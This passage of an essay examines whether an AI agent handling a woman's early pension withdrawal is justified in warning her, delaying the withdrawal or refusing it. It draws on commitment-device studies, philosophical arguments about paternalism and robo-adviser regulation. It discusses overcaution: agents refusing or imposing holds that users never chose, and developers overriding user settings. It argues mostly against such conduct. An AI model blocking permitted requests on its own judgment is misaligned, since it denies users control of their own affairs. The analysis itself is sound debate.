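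*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six ways of slowing people down, with 24 participants who used a chatbot for short writing tasks. One version made users draft their own answer before they saw the chatbot's. Another hid the chatbot's answer again after 15 seconds. All six increased the work, the time taken and people's sense that the writing was their own. They helped when people put the extra effort into the task, but got in the way when people spent it managing the interface. Chen and Gero dropped long delays from their designs because they might feel punitive. Nobody in the study had money at stake, but the results suggest that a pause would help the woman more if she spent it working out a budget than if she watched a timer.

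### Limits that people set for themselves

A commitment device is an arrangement people make to limit their own later choices. It protects a plan from later impulses but reduces flexibility. It fails if people never set the limit, set it badly or find a way around it.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested a savings account called SEED at a bank in the Philippines. Its only special feature was that clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had set. They surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, and 202 (28.4%) opened one. Most chose a date, according to a blog summary, *Ashraf, Karlan, and Yin (2006), on Commitment Savings Accounts* (2015). Women whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested present bias were more likely to open an account.

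*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* reports that, after a year, average savings balances had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group offered SEED than in the control group. The offered group's average includes people who declined. If the offer affected only the 28.4% who accepted it, their balances rose by about 285 percentage points more than they otherwise would have (81 ÷ 0.284).

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial of an account in which smokers deposited money for six months. Those who then passed a urine test for nicotine got the money back, and the rest forfeited it to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account signed up, but everyone offered it, including those who declined, was on average 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. The effect persisted in surprise tests at 12 months. If the effect came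 entirely from those who signed up, the contract raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. According to the published article's disclosures, Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers online commitment contracts, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.

Most people turned both offers down. In 2004, the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi reported much higher take-up for their Save More Tomorrow plan, which was easier to accept and to leave. At the manufacturing company that first used it, an adviser suggested that employees start saving more immediately. Of the 207 who declined, 162 (78%) agreed to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. They could drop out at any time, but 80% were still in the plan after the fourth rise. Over 40 months, the participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay. Thaler and Benartzi did not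 assign employees at random, so those who joined may have been keener to save than those who did not.

### Commitments that leak or break

Early gains in saving can shrink once people leave their jobs or take money out. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied American workplace pension plans that enrolled employees automatically or raised their saving rates unless they opted out. Many employees changed jobs or withdrew much of their savings when they left, and only 40% of those whose rate was due to rise by default accepted the first increase. After accounting for this, automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income and automatic increases raised it by 0.3%, according to the study's abstract.

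*Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, summarises the same study's comparison of employees hired before and after firms changed their plans. At firms that introduced both features together, the gap in saving rates was 0.8% of income with actual behaviour, compared with 3.5% under optimistic assumptions. *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and Laibson, 2018) found that automatic enrolment still added 4–5% of first-year pay to balances eight years after people joined a firm. Default saving does little to stop withdrawals like the one the woman wants, so a limit on withdrawals could protect some of the savings it adds.

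A commitment can also leave people worse off. John's *When Commitment Fails* describes another Philippine trial, in which bank clients were offered an account where they promised regular deposits and chose their own penalty for breaking the plan. Average savings rose, but 55% of those who joined defaulted and paid the penalty. They may have chosen penalties too small to keep them on track. The 10% tax on early withdrawals harms a saver in the same way if it fails to deter her.

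AI systems have so far mostly reminded people of their limits without enforcing them. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an assistant asked people what they meant to do at their computers, watched their screens and, if they drifted, sent a notice they could dismiss. In a three-week trial with 22 people, participants were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with simple reminders, as estimated by a language model. In earlier interviews, people objected to rigid blocking. One had switched off a blocker to study, then got distracted.

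Firmer limits may be more effective. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes an online learning platform that admitted students only if they had a current study booking. The paper attributes the scheme's success to this binding rule. An earlier trial of unenforced scheduling had found no effect, but it took place in a different setting. The platform also avoided low take-up by requiring every student to book. A developer could likewise impose a limit on all users, but then they would not have chosen it.

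Some users want restraint. *Beyond Tools* (2025), a study of heavy users of AI models, describes a woman who asked a chatbot about an impulse purchase because she wanted to hear that it was irrational, and then did not buy the item. A man in the same study consulted a chatbot instead of his friends because he knew it would help him justify his purchases.

### Confirmation, another person's agreement and refusal

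A second confirmation protects against slips and some misuse of an unattended phone. It takes little time, but people soon learn to click through a bare "Are you sure?" It would work better if the woman had to type the amount she would receive, $13,600, because she would have to notice the tax.

Requiring another person's agreement protects the woman from fraud and from periods when her own judgment fails, but she has to reveal her finances and give that person a veto. They may have their own interest in the decision, as would a sister who expects to inherit or a partner who wants the holiday. Unless the woman had chosen this arrangement, an agent that insisted on it would be treating her as though a court had appointed a guardian for her.

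Refusing protects her well only if she has no other way to get the money. She could log in and make the withdrawal herself, perhaps without learning about the tax, and she might stop telling the agent her plans. The agent has better grounds to decline if it has good evidence that a thief is giving the instructions, because following them would not be acting for her.

### The withdrawal with no earlier instruction

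Suppose the woman has never told her agent to protect her pension. Before it moves any money, the agent should tell her about the tax and what the withdrawal would cost her at 67. It should give that cost as a range, such as $34,700 to $58,200, because nobody knows how fast her savings will grow. It does not need to predict that she will regret the trip.

It could then ask about things her accounts don't show, such as whether the dates can move. If they can, she could pay for a $13,600 trip by saving about $1,130 a month for a year. If they can't, she could still restore what the account would have held at 67 by putting in about $114 a month extra from now on, or $162 a month if she waited five years to start. She might agree to take this from her next pay rise, as in Save More Tomorrow, though many people in the later studies opted out when the time came.

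The agent can also keep her options open without slowing her down. It could book refundable flights and leave her savings invested until the bill is due. If she withdraws money from her IRA, US tax rules generally let her put it back within 60 days without owing tax on it, provided she still has the money, but only once in any 12 months. After the 60 days, she could rebuild the account only within the yearly contribution limit.

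If she still wants the money, the agent should withdraw it and keep a record of what it told her. It has no good reason to force a delay, because present bias would change her choice only if her long-run discount rate fell within a narrow range, and the agent is unlikely to know her rate that precisely. If she were emptying her account and had nothing else to retire on, a dollar might matter far more to her at 67 than now, and the case for pressing her to reconsider would not depend on small differences in the discount rate.

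Other facts would also change what the agent should do:

| Change in the facts | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| She wants $300 | Mention the tax in one sentence and proceed |
| She wants all $200,000 in her account | Explain that higher tax bands would apply, show what she would have left to live on at 67, suggest a human adviser and ask her to confirm, then comply |
| She is about to buy non-refundable tickets | Give the warning before she buys them, not when she withdraws the money |
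| The agent is unsure what type of account she has | Check before quoting a tax bill, because the rules differ |
| Her father may be too ill to travel next year | State the tax, leave out the suggestion to wait, and act the same day |
| A stranger on the phone has told her to move the money quickly | Pause, explain that this is a common sign of fraud, and help her check |

### The withdrawal with a limit from a year before

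Now suppose that a year ago she told her agent to wait 14 days if she ever asked to withdraw more than $5,000 for anything but an emergency, and to remind her why she had set the limit. She set it because she had watched her mother run short of money in retirement. The agent no longer has to decide how to weigh her present views against her long-run ones, because she has told it how to handle a conflict between them.

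The AI system should give her the same information as before, remind her of her mother, and tell her the date the money will leave the account. Meanwhile, it can reserve refundable flights so that she doesn't miss the trip by waiting. If she has not changed her mind after 14 days, it should make the withdrawal without reopening the argument, because she made her decision while the money was two weeks away and has met the condition she set.

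The instruction may not fit if her father has fallen ill since she gave it. The agent can ask her what she wants, whereas the judge in *Gillmore* could not ask the settlor. The agent should point out that she did not mention family illness when she set the limit, and let her decide whether this counts as an emergency. She could lose her last chance to travel with her father if the agent wrongly enforced the wait, whereas she might still be able to return the money within 60 days if it wrongly waived the wait.

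Her limit is weaker than a SEED account because she can bypass her agent and withdraw the money herself, whereas the bank in the Philippines held the deposits. The agent should tell her this when she sets the limit, so that she does not think her savings are locked.

### When she should be able to cancel her limit

A limit she can cancel the moment she wants to spend is only a reminder, but if she can never cancel it, a company is holding a competent adult to a guess she made a year ago. Even self-binding psychiatric directives hold people to their earlier choices only during illness. A reasonable compromise would let her tighten the limit immediately and loosen or cancel it at any time with the same 14 days' notice, so she would gain nothing by cancelling it just to book a flight.

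A user should be able to cancel a limit without notice in an emergency, if her circumstances have changed unexpectedly, or if she misunderstood the limit when she set it. The same applies if the developer switched the limit on by default, since she never chose it. The agent could ask her once a year whether to renew it. Breaking the limit should not cost her money, because many of the savers in John's study ended up paying penalties.

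A developer that earned a fee on her invested savings would profit as long as the limit stayed in place, so it should not judge whether her reason for cancelling is good enough. The agent should accept the reason she gives. She could invent an emergency, but having to lie to her assistant might make her reconsider.

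## The objection from autonomy

With or without an earlier limit, the agent ends up doing what the woman asks. Someone worried about her old age may think this protects her too little, and someone who values her freedom may object even to the warning. They disagree about paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions for it: an act or omission interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented, and the only reason for the act or omission is a belief that it will be good for her.

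Telling her about the $6,400 in tax does not meet the first condition, because she can still do everything she could do before. Enforcing a 14-day wait that she set herself does not meet the second. A delay or refusal she never agreed to could meet all three. (A stranger who declined to help her withdraw money would not be interfering with her, but she gave this agent access to her accounts so that it would follow her instructions.)

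### The right to choose badly

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force a competent adult to do something only to prevent harm to other people. Her own good is a reason to argue or plead with her, but not to compel her. On this view, the agent may warn her or even try to talk her out of the holiday, but it may not stop her.

In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. The first is that interference usually does more harm than good, which creates only a presumption against it, because interference might sometimes help. The second is that free choice is valuable in itself. Mill wrote that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". The second argument would protect the holiday even if the agent could prove that she would be happier saving the money.

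The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's position in *Harm to Self* (1986). He opposed the doctrine, quoted in Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, that preventing harm to the person who acts is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition. Feinberg thought the law should leave people alone if their choice was voluntary enough.

The usual illustration is Mill's damaged bridge. A man is about to cross it, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him, but a hard paternalist might still stop him.

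The woman's agent can warn her in one sentence, so soft paternalism justifies delaying her only until she has read the warning. Feinberg wanted stronger evidence that a choice was voluntary when the possible harm was greater or harder to undo. His view supports asking her more questions before she empties the account than before she withdraws $300.

Mill and Feinberg were mainly concerned with the power of society and the state. If a company's agent declines to make an early withdrawal, the user can still log in and make it herself. The objection from rights is therefore weaker against one company's refusal than against a law, particularly if the company told her about the policy before she signed up. The objection would become stronger if most people came to access their money through such agents.

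### The case for coercion

Some philosophers deny that adults have such a strong right to make their own mistakes. Conly (2013) argues in *Against Autonomy* that people reason so badly, and so predictably, that governments should often stop them from making mistakes. She would ban cigarettes, raise compulsory saving and limit personal debt. She thinks many ordinary choices are like that of someone about to drink antifreeze because he believes it is a sports drink, and she would grab his arm if he refused to listen.

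Conly also doubts that anyone can draw Feinberg's line. A motorcyclist may know that riding without a helmet is dangerous but never have vividly imagined the injury, and it is unclear whether he counts as informed. Similarly, the woman could read the figure of $58,200 without imagining life at 67. But if vivid imagination were the test, hardly anyone would be informed about anything 27 years away. Cautious savers would fail it too if they had never imagined the trips they will miss.

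Conly sets four conditions for coercion. The activity must conflict with the person's own long-term ends, the measure must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and it must be the most efficient way to get the result. Her clearest example of success is New York City's ban on artificial trans fats. A year of urging restaurants to stop using them voluntarily had achieved nothing, but after the ban the share of restaurants using them fell from 50% to less than 2%. Diners lost very little, since nobody has a particular taste for trans fats.

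Refusing the woman's withdrawal would fail most of these tests. The holiday may serve her long-term ends, especially if her father is ill. The refusal might not work, because she can withdraw the money herself. A warning would burden her less and would address her most likely mistake. Conly also opposes arranged marriages and official control of careers, because nobody knows enough about what will make a particular person happy, and choosing to take a last trip with a father is more like those choices than like choosing a frying oil.

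Conly's argument could support stricter pension laws. American workplace plans already restrict withdrawals, and Congress could extend the restriction to IRAs. But she gives this power to elected governments and does not want private individuals interfering in each other's lives. Even a reader who accepted everything in her book would have little reason to let a software company decide which withdrawals to allow.

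### Freedom at 40 and freedom at 67

A different reply accepts that autonomy matters but treats it as something a person has over a whole life, so choices made now can reduce it. Mill himself thought people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this as limiting autonomy in the short run to protect it in the long run. The same reasoning could justify banning drugs that destroy the mind.

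Suppose the woman has $200,000 in her account and adds nothing more. At 5% a year after inflation, it would grow to about $746,700 before tax by the time she is 67. If she withdrew $20,000 now, it would grow to about $672,000. She would have a tenth less to spend in retirement, but would be just as able to run her own life. A slavery contract takes away nearly every later choice, so an argument against such contracts does not apply to the holiday. The argument would be more relevant if she had no other savings and wanted to empty the account. It would then support urging her to reconsider, and perhaps a short delay, because she could not easily undo the decision.

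A protective agent could also reduce her autonomy. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who keep replacing their own reflection with an AI system's guidance may come to trust their intuition less. Conly, following Aristotle, argues instead that people who make good decisions get better at making them, even when others guide them. The short experiments with GPT-5 and fractions suggest otherwise for people who mostly ask for answers, though they are weak evidence about the effects of 27 years of financial advice. An agent that explained its calculations would probably do less damage than one that blocked bad choices, because the user would still be making the decisions.

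### Doubting an adult's judgment

An agent can insult someone without limiting her freedom. The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that paternalism is wrong because it rests on a negative judgment. One person tries to improve another's life because he thinks she would handle the decision badly even with the relevant information. Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher, objects when people think their judgment is better than someone else's and so substitute it for hers on a matter that is hers to control. Both would object to the agent's refusal even though the woman could log in and withdraw the money herself.

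A first warning does not insult her judgment, since it implies only that she may lack a fact. Repeating it twice more after she has read and dismissed it suggests that she cannot be trusted to have understood it. Deceiving her would be worse. If the bank could release the money in a day and the agent told her it would take a week, she would unknowingly lose six days in which she could have acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats even well-meant lies as wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, and six days of unwanted reflection hardly seem enough.

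Conly answers that "it is not disrespectful to accurately estimate someone's abilities". This is persuasive if the estimate is about the person herself, but suppose the agent knows only that 60% of people who make early withdrawals regret them. Refusing everyone would overrule the 40% who would not have regretted withdrawing, whereas telling her the figure would let her compare herself with the people who did. Even evidence about her own past is hard to interpret without her help. For example, she might have cancelled the savings payments because her rent went up.

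Conly also points out that everybody has these weaknesses, so nobody can claim to belong to a superior group. That is a good defence of a law that binds the legislators who pass it, but a company that overrules its customers treats its own judgment about their lives as better than theirs.

### Agreement given in advance

The objection from respect is much weaker if the woman asked for the restriction. When the agent enforces her 14-day wait, it acts on her own doubts about her judgment in the moment. Her agreement can justify a delay, or even a refusal if she asked for one, as long as she can still cancel the arrangement on the terms she accepted.

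Some philosophers extend this to agreements that nobody has made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a contractualist view on which interference is justified if everyone would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. For example, people who know they undervalue future benefits might agree to a law requiring seat belts.

Presumed consent is a weak basis for an agent to refuse a user's request. Most people offered a locked savings account or a stop-smoking contract turned it down, so a developer cannot assume that its users would agree to a lock on their pensions. It would have to argue that they would agree if they were thinking clearly, and it would then need to know what each of them would want in that state. A line in the terms of service would not help much either, since a user might accept it without noticing.

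### Whether people have "true" preferences

Economists often treat an inconsistent choice as a mistake and try to work out what the person would have chosen without it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Sugden's summary of the argument, *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, adds that the method assumes this agent reasons its way to preferences that do not depend on context.

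Infante and colleagues doubt that psychology supports the idea of a hidden set of consistent preferences. Their objection goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants. If Infante and colleagues are right, there may be no fact about how much the woman "really" cares about being 67 until she thinks about it, and her answer may depend on how the question comes up.

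Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, assume for the sake of argument that true preferences exist, and ask how an outsider could find them. In their example, a man with present bias values money at 90% of its worth a year earlier when both dates are in the future, but at 80% when the earlier date is now. He would be consistent if he always used either figure. Economists usually favour the more patient one, 90%, as O'Donoghue and Rabin did with their long-run view.

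Rizzo and Whitman give several reasons to doubt that choice. A dieter who orders tiramisu after promising not to may be weak-willed, or may only now have realised how good it looks. Patience about the distant future may be a failure of imagination, since people see little difference between waiting 101 days and 111, but a large one between 1 day and 11. Excessive prudence also causes regret. Kivetz and Keinan, whose studies Rizzo and Whitman cite, found that guilt about indulgence fades over the years while regret about missed pleasures grows.

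One finding they cite also weakens the case for making people wait. Glimcher and colleagues found that people were as impatient when choosing between 60 and 61 days from now as between today and tomorrow, as long as day 60 was the earliest option. The juice experiment suggested the opposite, but if Glimcher's result holds for pensions, telling the woman that her money will take two weeks may do little to change her preference.

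There are also more than two rates to choose from. In Richard Thaler's early experiments, the yearly rate was 345% over one month, 120% over one year and 19% over ten years. Even at 19%, the $58,200 she would keep at 67 is worth only about $530 to her today, so an adviser who took 19% as her true rate would tell her to book the flights.

Rizzo and Whitman also cite a study of gifts. People got 10% to 18% more value per dollar from things they had bought themselves than from gifts from friends and relatives, although partners, and possibly grandparents, chose about as well as the recipients. Rizzo and Whitman suggest that if relatives struggle to choose a sweater, a government will struggle with harder decisions. This argument is weaker against an agent that has read years of her messages and bank statements. But she can judge a sweater within days, and even a well-informed agent has no evidence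 of what she will be like at 67.

Rizzo and Whitman's most useful suggestion is to look for evidence of self-control problems in the steps people take to restrain themselves. If a worker who often spends his wages at a bar on the way home starts taking a different route, or asks his employer to pay him by bank transfer, he shows both that he has a problem and that he is trying to solve it. The drinking alone does not show that he lacks self-control. Saying that he wants to save more is weaker evidence than changing his route, because it takes almost no effort. By this standard, the woman's 14-day limit is much stronger evidence than a remark last winter about wanting a comfortable retirement. Rizzo and Whitman conclude that an expert's knowledge of human bias can help a particular person only "by way of advice". An agent could therefore offer her a limit and see whether she accepted it, but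 could not infer that she needed one and impose it.

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) replies to Infante and colleagues by separating and questioning three of their criticisms: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of trying to satisfy them. Separating the criticisms also helps in the retirement case. The agent can know that the woman is wrong if she expects to receive $20,000 without having a theory of an inner self, but it would need such a theory to tell her that she is wrong about how much she cares about being 67.

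In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Collins explains that Sugden's alternative is to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which starts from what people could agree to. An agent built on that idea might look for cheaper flights, explain the 60-day rule for returning the money, and let the user choose among the results.

### No neutral way to present a choice

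Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reply that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and people tend to take what is there. Thaler and Sunstein argue that whoever arranges the options might as well make it easier for people to reach their own goals. They call such arrangements nudges, which they define as changing behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives.

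The agent cannot avoid this problem either. It can tell the woman that she will keep 68% of the withdrawal or that she will lose 32% to tax. Both statements describe the same fact, but people often respond differently to them. Patients are more willing to have an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. The agent also has to decide whether to mention the tax before or after showing her the photographs of the hotel.

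Their argument justifies choosing an order and a default with care, but not a refusal, which removes an option, or a delay that makes her miss the cheap fare. Some arrangements are also unacceptable even though every arrangement has some effect. For example, the need to put a withdrawal button somewhere does not justify an agent's hiding it behind six menus.

A nudge can still work when people know about it. In a 2014 study of choices about end-of-life care, a default still worked after people learned that somebody had chosen it because defaults are usually effective. So the agent could explain that it puts the after-tax amount first because people often overlook the tax, and she could tell it to stop.

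### One company's idea of a good life

An overcautious uncle can influence only his own family, but a rule OpenAI adopted for ChatGPT could affect the 200 million people who ask it about money each month. If the rule were wrong for one in 20 of them, it would be wrong for 10 million people, and in the same direction. People could once get a second opinion from an adviser with different prejudices, but that is harder if everyone consults the same model.

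Denton and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to users' long-term well-being, but they acknowledge the danger of paternalism. They point out that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures, and they do not want developers to replace immediate preferences with "a single fixed conception of long-term welfare". They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values. In some families, taking an elderly father back to his birthplace is a duty. An agent trained to classify travel as leisure would misunderstand the woman's request, and it would find nothing in her accounts to correct the mistake.

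A published statement would let people argue with the developer's values, but the developer's staff might still not notice how much they were steering people. In experiments described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Americans on the left supported nudges when the examples had liberal aims and opposed the same nudges when the examples had conservative aims, while those on the right did the reverse. Similarly, staff who all save diligently for retirement may see pressure to save as just good advice.

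In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) considers what happens when a developer changes an assistant that people already use. In his main case, the developer decides that users would be better off if the assistant resisted their requests more often. Although it expects to lose engagement, the developer makes the change after announcing it and explaining why. Some users return to find that the update has overridden settings they chose.

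Lange argues that the developer has breached the duty of good faith, even though it has not put its own profits first and has told users the truth. That duty requires a fiduciary to use its authority for purposes consistent with the relationship and with what the beneficiary can reasonably expect. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently but lets her own ideological commitments guide her. The developer would be in breach even if it were right about what is good for users, because they signed up for an assistant and did not authorise the company to improve their lives.

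Lange allows such changes, but if a developer's main reason is its own view of users' welfare, he asks it to give a stronger justification than usual and, where possible, to offer alternatives that users can configure. He also wants the developer to record its reasons for later review and, where feasible, to involve established users in the decision. For example, if an update made the woman's agent hold every large withdrawal for 14 days, the developer would have to explain why and, if it could, let her keep the old behaviour.

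The duty of good faith applies only after people enrol, and Lange gives developers wide freedom in designing the original product. A company could so build the 14-day hold into a new product without breaching the duty. That is reasonable while customers can choose a different product, but new customers would have little protection if every large developer built in the same hold.

Concern for users can also hide another motive. A developer that earns a fee on invested savings would profit from the hold, and could still sincerely believe that it was protecting her pension. Lange allows changes made to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect minors, but the safety reason must be the one the developer actually acts on. Although outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, they can check whether its records show that anyone considered the fee, and whether the company applied the same hold to transfers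 into its own funds.

The same update might be acceptable for one reason and not for another. Lange regards sycophancy as a failure of loyalty and candour, so a developer that made its assistant contradict false statements about tax would be correcting a fault, but one that made it argue against holidays would be imposing a view about how to live. He also notes that a developer has to watch users more closely to find harms they cannot see for themselves, which gives it more power over them. An agent that tracked the woman's mood to protect her from impulsive spending would know when she was easiest to persuade.

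### Children and people in crisis

Mill's argument was about competent adults. He thought that for children, the burden of proof falls on whoever opposes protection. An assistant that gives a 12-year-old homework hints instead of answers does not insult her, because she is still acquiring the judgment that an adult is entitled to use. Her parents and teachers have a better claim than the developer to decide how strict the assistant should be.

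Teenagers fall between young children and adults. English law lets a 15-year-old who understands a medical treatment consent to it, but a court can overrule a refusal that puts the child's life at risk. A developer could similarly let a teenager tighten a spending limit alone but ask a parent before letting the teenager loosen it.

An adult in a crisis may have temporarily lost the capacity for autonomous choice, which the objection from autonomy is meant to protect. A woman in a manic episode who tells her agent to give away her savings may not be making a voluntary choice in Feinberg's sense. Soft paternalism then supports a delay while somebody finds out whether her choice is voluntary. For the same reason, many people who reject hard paternalism would still stop a suicide attempt long enough to learn whether the person has a treatable depression.

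These cases are hard to recognise. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 withdrawal requests come from people in a crisis, and that a detector finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 2,088 people, of whom only about one in 23 would be in a crisis. If the agent refused every flagged request, it would treat nearly 2,000 competent adults as incapable to protect 90 people. Asking a question or pausing briefly would burden those adults much less and still give the 90 some protection.

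Lange adds that the developer is also making a judgment when it decides who has lost the ability to judge their own situation. He thinks people with no commercial interest in the answer may need to review that decision, and that the developer should not have the final say. A user can also reduce the problem in advance. If the woman had a history of manic episodes, she could name a sister or a doctor for the agent to contact and describe the warning signs herself, so the agent would not rely only on the company's idea of a crisis.

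## What robo-advice regulation requires and what it has achieved

Robo-advisers are investment advisers that manage clients' money mainly by algorithm. For more than a decade, they have made judgments about clients without meeting them. In the United States, the companies that run them owe those clients a fiduciary duty. The record of robo-advisers is the longest test so far of whether such a duty can make software serve its users.

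### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

A new client fills in an online form. *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* (Anderson, Burns and colleagues, 2017) lists the usual questions: age, income, financial goals, risk tolerance and investment horizon (how long the money can stay invested). Many firms base the portfolio mainly or entirely on the answers.

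According to Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, the software then builds a portfolio, often using modern portfolio theory to find the highest expected return for a given level of risk. Afterwards, it monitors the account, rebalances it when prices move, and may sell losing investments to reduce the client's tax.

In the simplest version of the theory, a client can hold only shares and a safe asset. The software maximises the expected return minus a penalty for risk, and the fraction of the money that goes into shares is:

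w = m / (A × σ²)

Here m is the extra return the firm expects from shares, σ is their volatility, and A is the client's aversion to risk, which the firm estimates from the questionnaire. If m is 5% and σ is 18%, a client with an A of 3 would hold 51% in shares, and a more nervous client with an A of 5 would hold 31%. Real firms use more kinds of investment, and many assign each client to one of a few ready-made portfolios.

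Rebalancing can work against a client's impulses. Suppose $60,000 of a $100,000 account is in shares, and shares fall by 30%. The account is now worth $82,000, of which $42,000 is in shares. To get back to 60%, the software buys another $7,200 of shares when many people would rather sell.

If the woman's IRA were with a robo-adviser, she would have filled in the form while thinking about retirement, not a holiday. But her answers would determine only how the company invested her money. Feng and colleagues note that most robo-advisers manage portfolios but do not offer full financial planning. If she asked for $20,000, the company would normally sell some of her investments and pay her.

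### Why the company is a fiduciary

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers firms that charge for advice about securities, with no general exemption for advice given by software. The US Supreme Court held in 1963 that the Act treats advisers as fiduciaries. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, defined robo-advisers in a press release as registered advisers that use algorithms to advise clients online, "with often limited human interaction" (SEC (2017)).

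Regulators have disagreed about whether software can meet the fiduciary standard. In 2016 the Massachusetts Securities Division said that fully automated advisers might be inherently unable to act as fiduciaries, partly because they found out so little about their clients. At the federal level, however, the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) applies the same duties of care and loyalty to automated advisers as to human ones.

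The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. The firm must ask an ordinary investor about finances, experience and goals, and generally must ask again after an important change, such as retirement or divorce. If the client pays a continuing fee, the firm usually has to keep monitoring the account. The duty of loyalty requires the firm to eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Even then, the firm must act in the client's best interest. A contract can limit the firm's services, but the client cannot waive either duty.

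The SEC quotes a legal scholar's description of the fiduciary's task as "to adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". This works well when a client's goals are consistent, but the woman has at least two that conflict, and the SEC offers no rule for choosing between them. It does list time horizon and the cost of exit among the factors an adviser should consider when recommending an investment. An adviser who urged her to cash in her IRA and buy something else would therefore have to consider the $6,400 in tax. If taking the money out was her own idea, the adviser has made no recommendation to which those factors would apply.

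### When a client's answers or choices conflict

SEC staff came closer to addressing her problem in guidance they published in February 2017. The guidance offered suggestions, not new rules (Silver and Moss, 2017, *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update on Robo-Advisers*).

A client might tell a robo-adviser both that she could not bear to lose money and that she wants the highest possible growth. A human adviser would probably ask what she meant. Staff suggested that a robo-adviser could alert the client to the inconsistency, flag it for the firm, or do both. They also suggested putting explanations or examples beside questions that people might misunderstand.

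Many firms let clients reject the recommended portfolio and choose another. Staff also suggested that, in these cases, the firm explain why it thinks other portfolios may better suit the client's objective and risk profile. The firm could also use a pop-up box to point out that the chosen portfolio may not fit the stated objective. Staff did not suggest blocking the choice or making the client wait.

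This is much like OpenAI's rule that its models should warn users and then comply. The protection is limited because the pop-up compares the client's choice with an objective she may have entered five minutes earlier. If she was feeling reckless when she filled in the form, her portfolio will match her answers and she will see no alert.

Staff also suggested that firms disclose when they might override their own algorithms. Betterment, one of the largest robo-advisers, had suspended trading for about two and a half hours without telling its customers on the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016. The pause may have saved some customers from selling at a bad price, but it also delayed anyone with a good reason to sell, and few could have known when they signed up that the company might do this.

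A separate rule gives robo-advisers a reason to respect clients' own limits. A firm that manages thousands of small accounts in similar ways risks having to register as an investment fund. Anderson, Burns and colleagues explain that Rule 3a-4 protects the firm from this if it meets conditions that include following any reasonable restrictions clients impose and keeping knowledgeable staff available to talk to them. A typical restriction is a ban on tobacco shares. The woman's 14-day wait is a different kind of restriction, but a firm that can ban different shares in each account could presumably set a different waiting period for each one too.

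### European suitability rules

Suitability is the requirement that investment advice fit the client's circumstances and objectives. Under the EU's main investment law, MiFID II, a firm that gives advice must not recommend anything if none of its products is suitable for the client, and a firm that manages a portfolio must not make unsuitable trades.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued guidelines on these rules in 2018 and has since revised them. The guidelines cover both robo-advice and human advice. Firms should find out how long the client wants to hold an investment, whether she may need the money sooner, and whether she could afford to lose it. They should also check her answers for possible contradictions, such as a cautious attitude to risk combined with ambitious investment goals. Firms should not rely on clients' own ratings of their financial knowledge,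 and should ask more objective questions instead.

The question about how much a client can afford to lose matters most for the client's later interests. A 40-year-old might want to put her whole pension into one company, but a European adviser who knew that she had nothing else to retire on at 67 could not recommend it, however strongly she wanted it.

The regulation would not limit what she did with her own money. If she chose the investment herself and only asked the firm to buy it, the firm would not be giving advice. For complex products, the firm would have to check whether she had the knowledge and experience to understand the risks, and warn her if she did not. She could then generally go ahead.

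### What the SEC has punished

The SEC's largest robo-adviser case involved Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a Charles Schwab service that charged no advisory fee but held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash. Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions, holding this cash would lower clients' returns without reducing their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between what borrowers paid and what clients received.

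Schwab had told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. The total included about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty.

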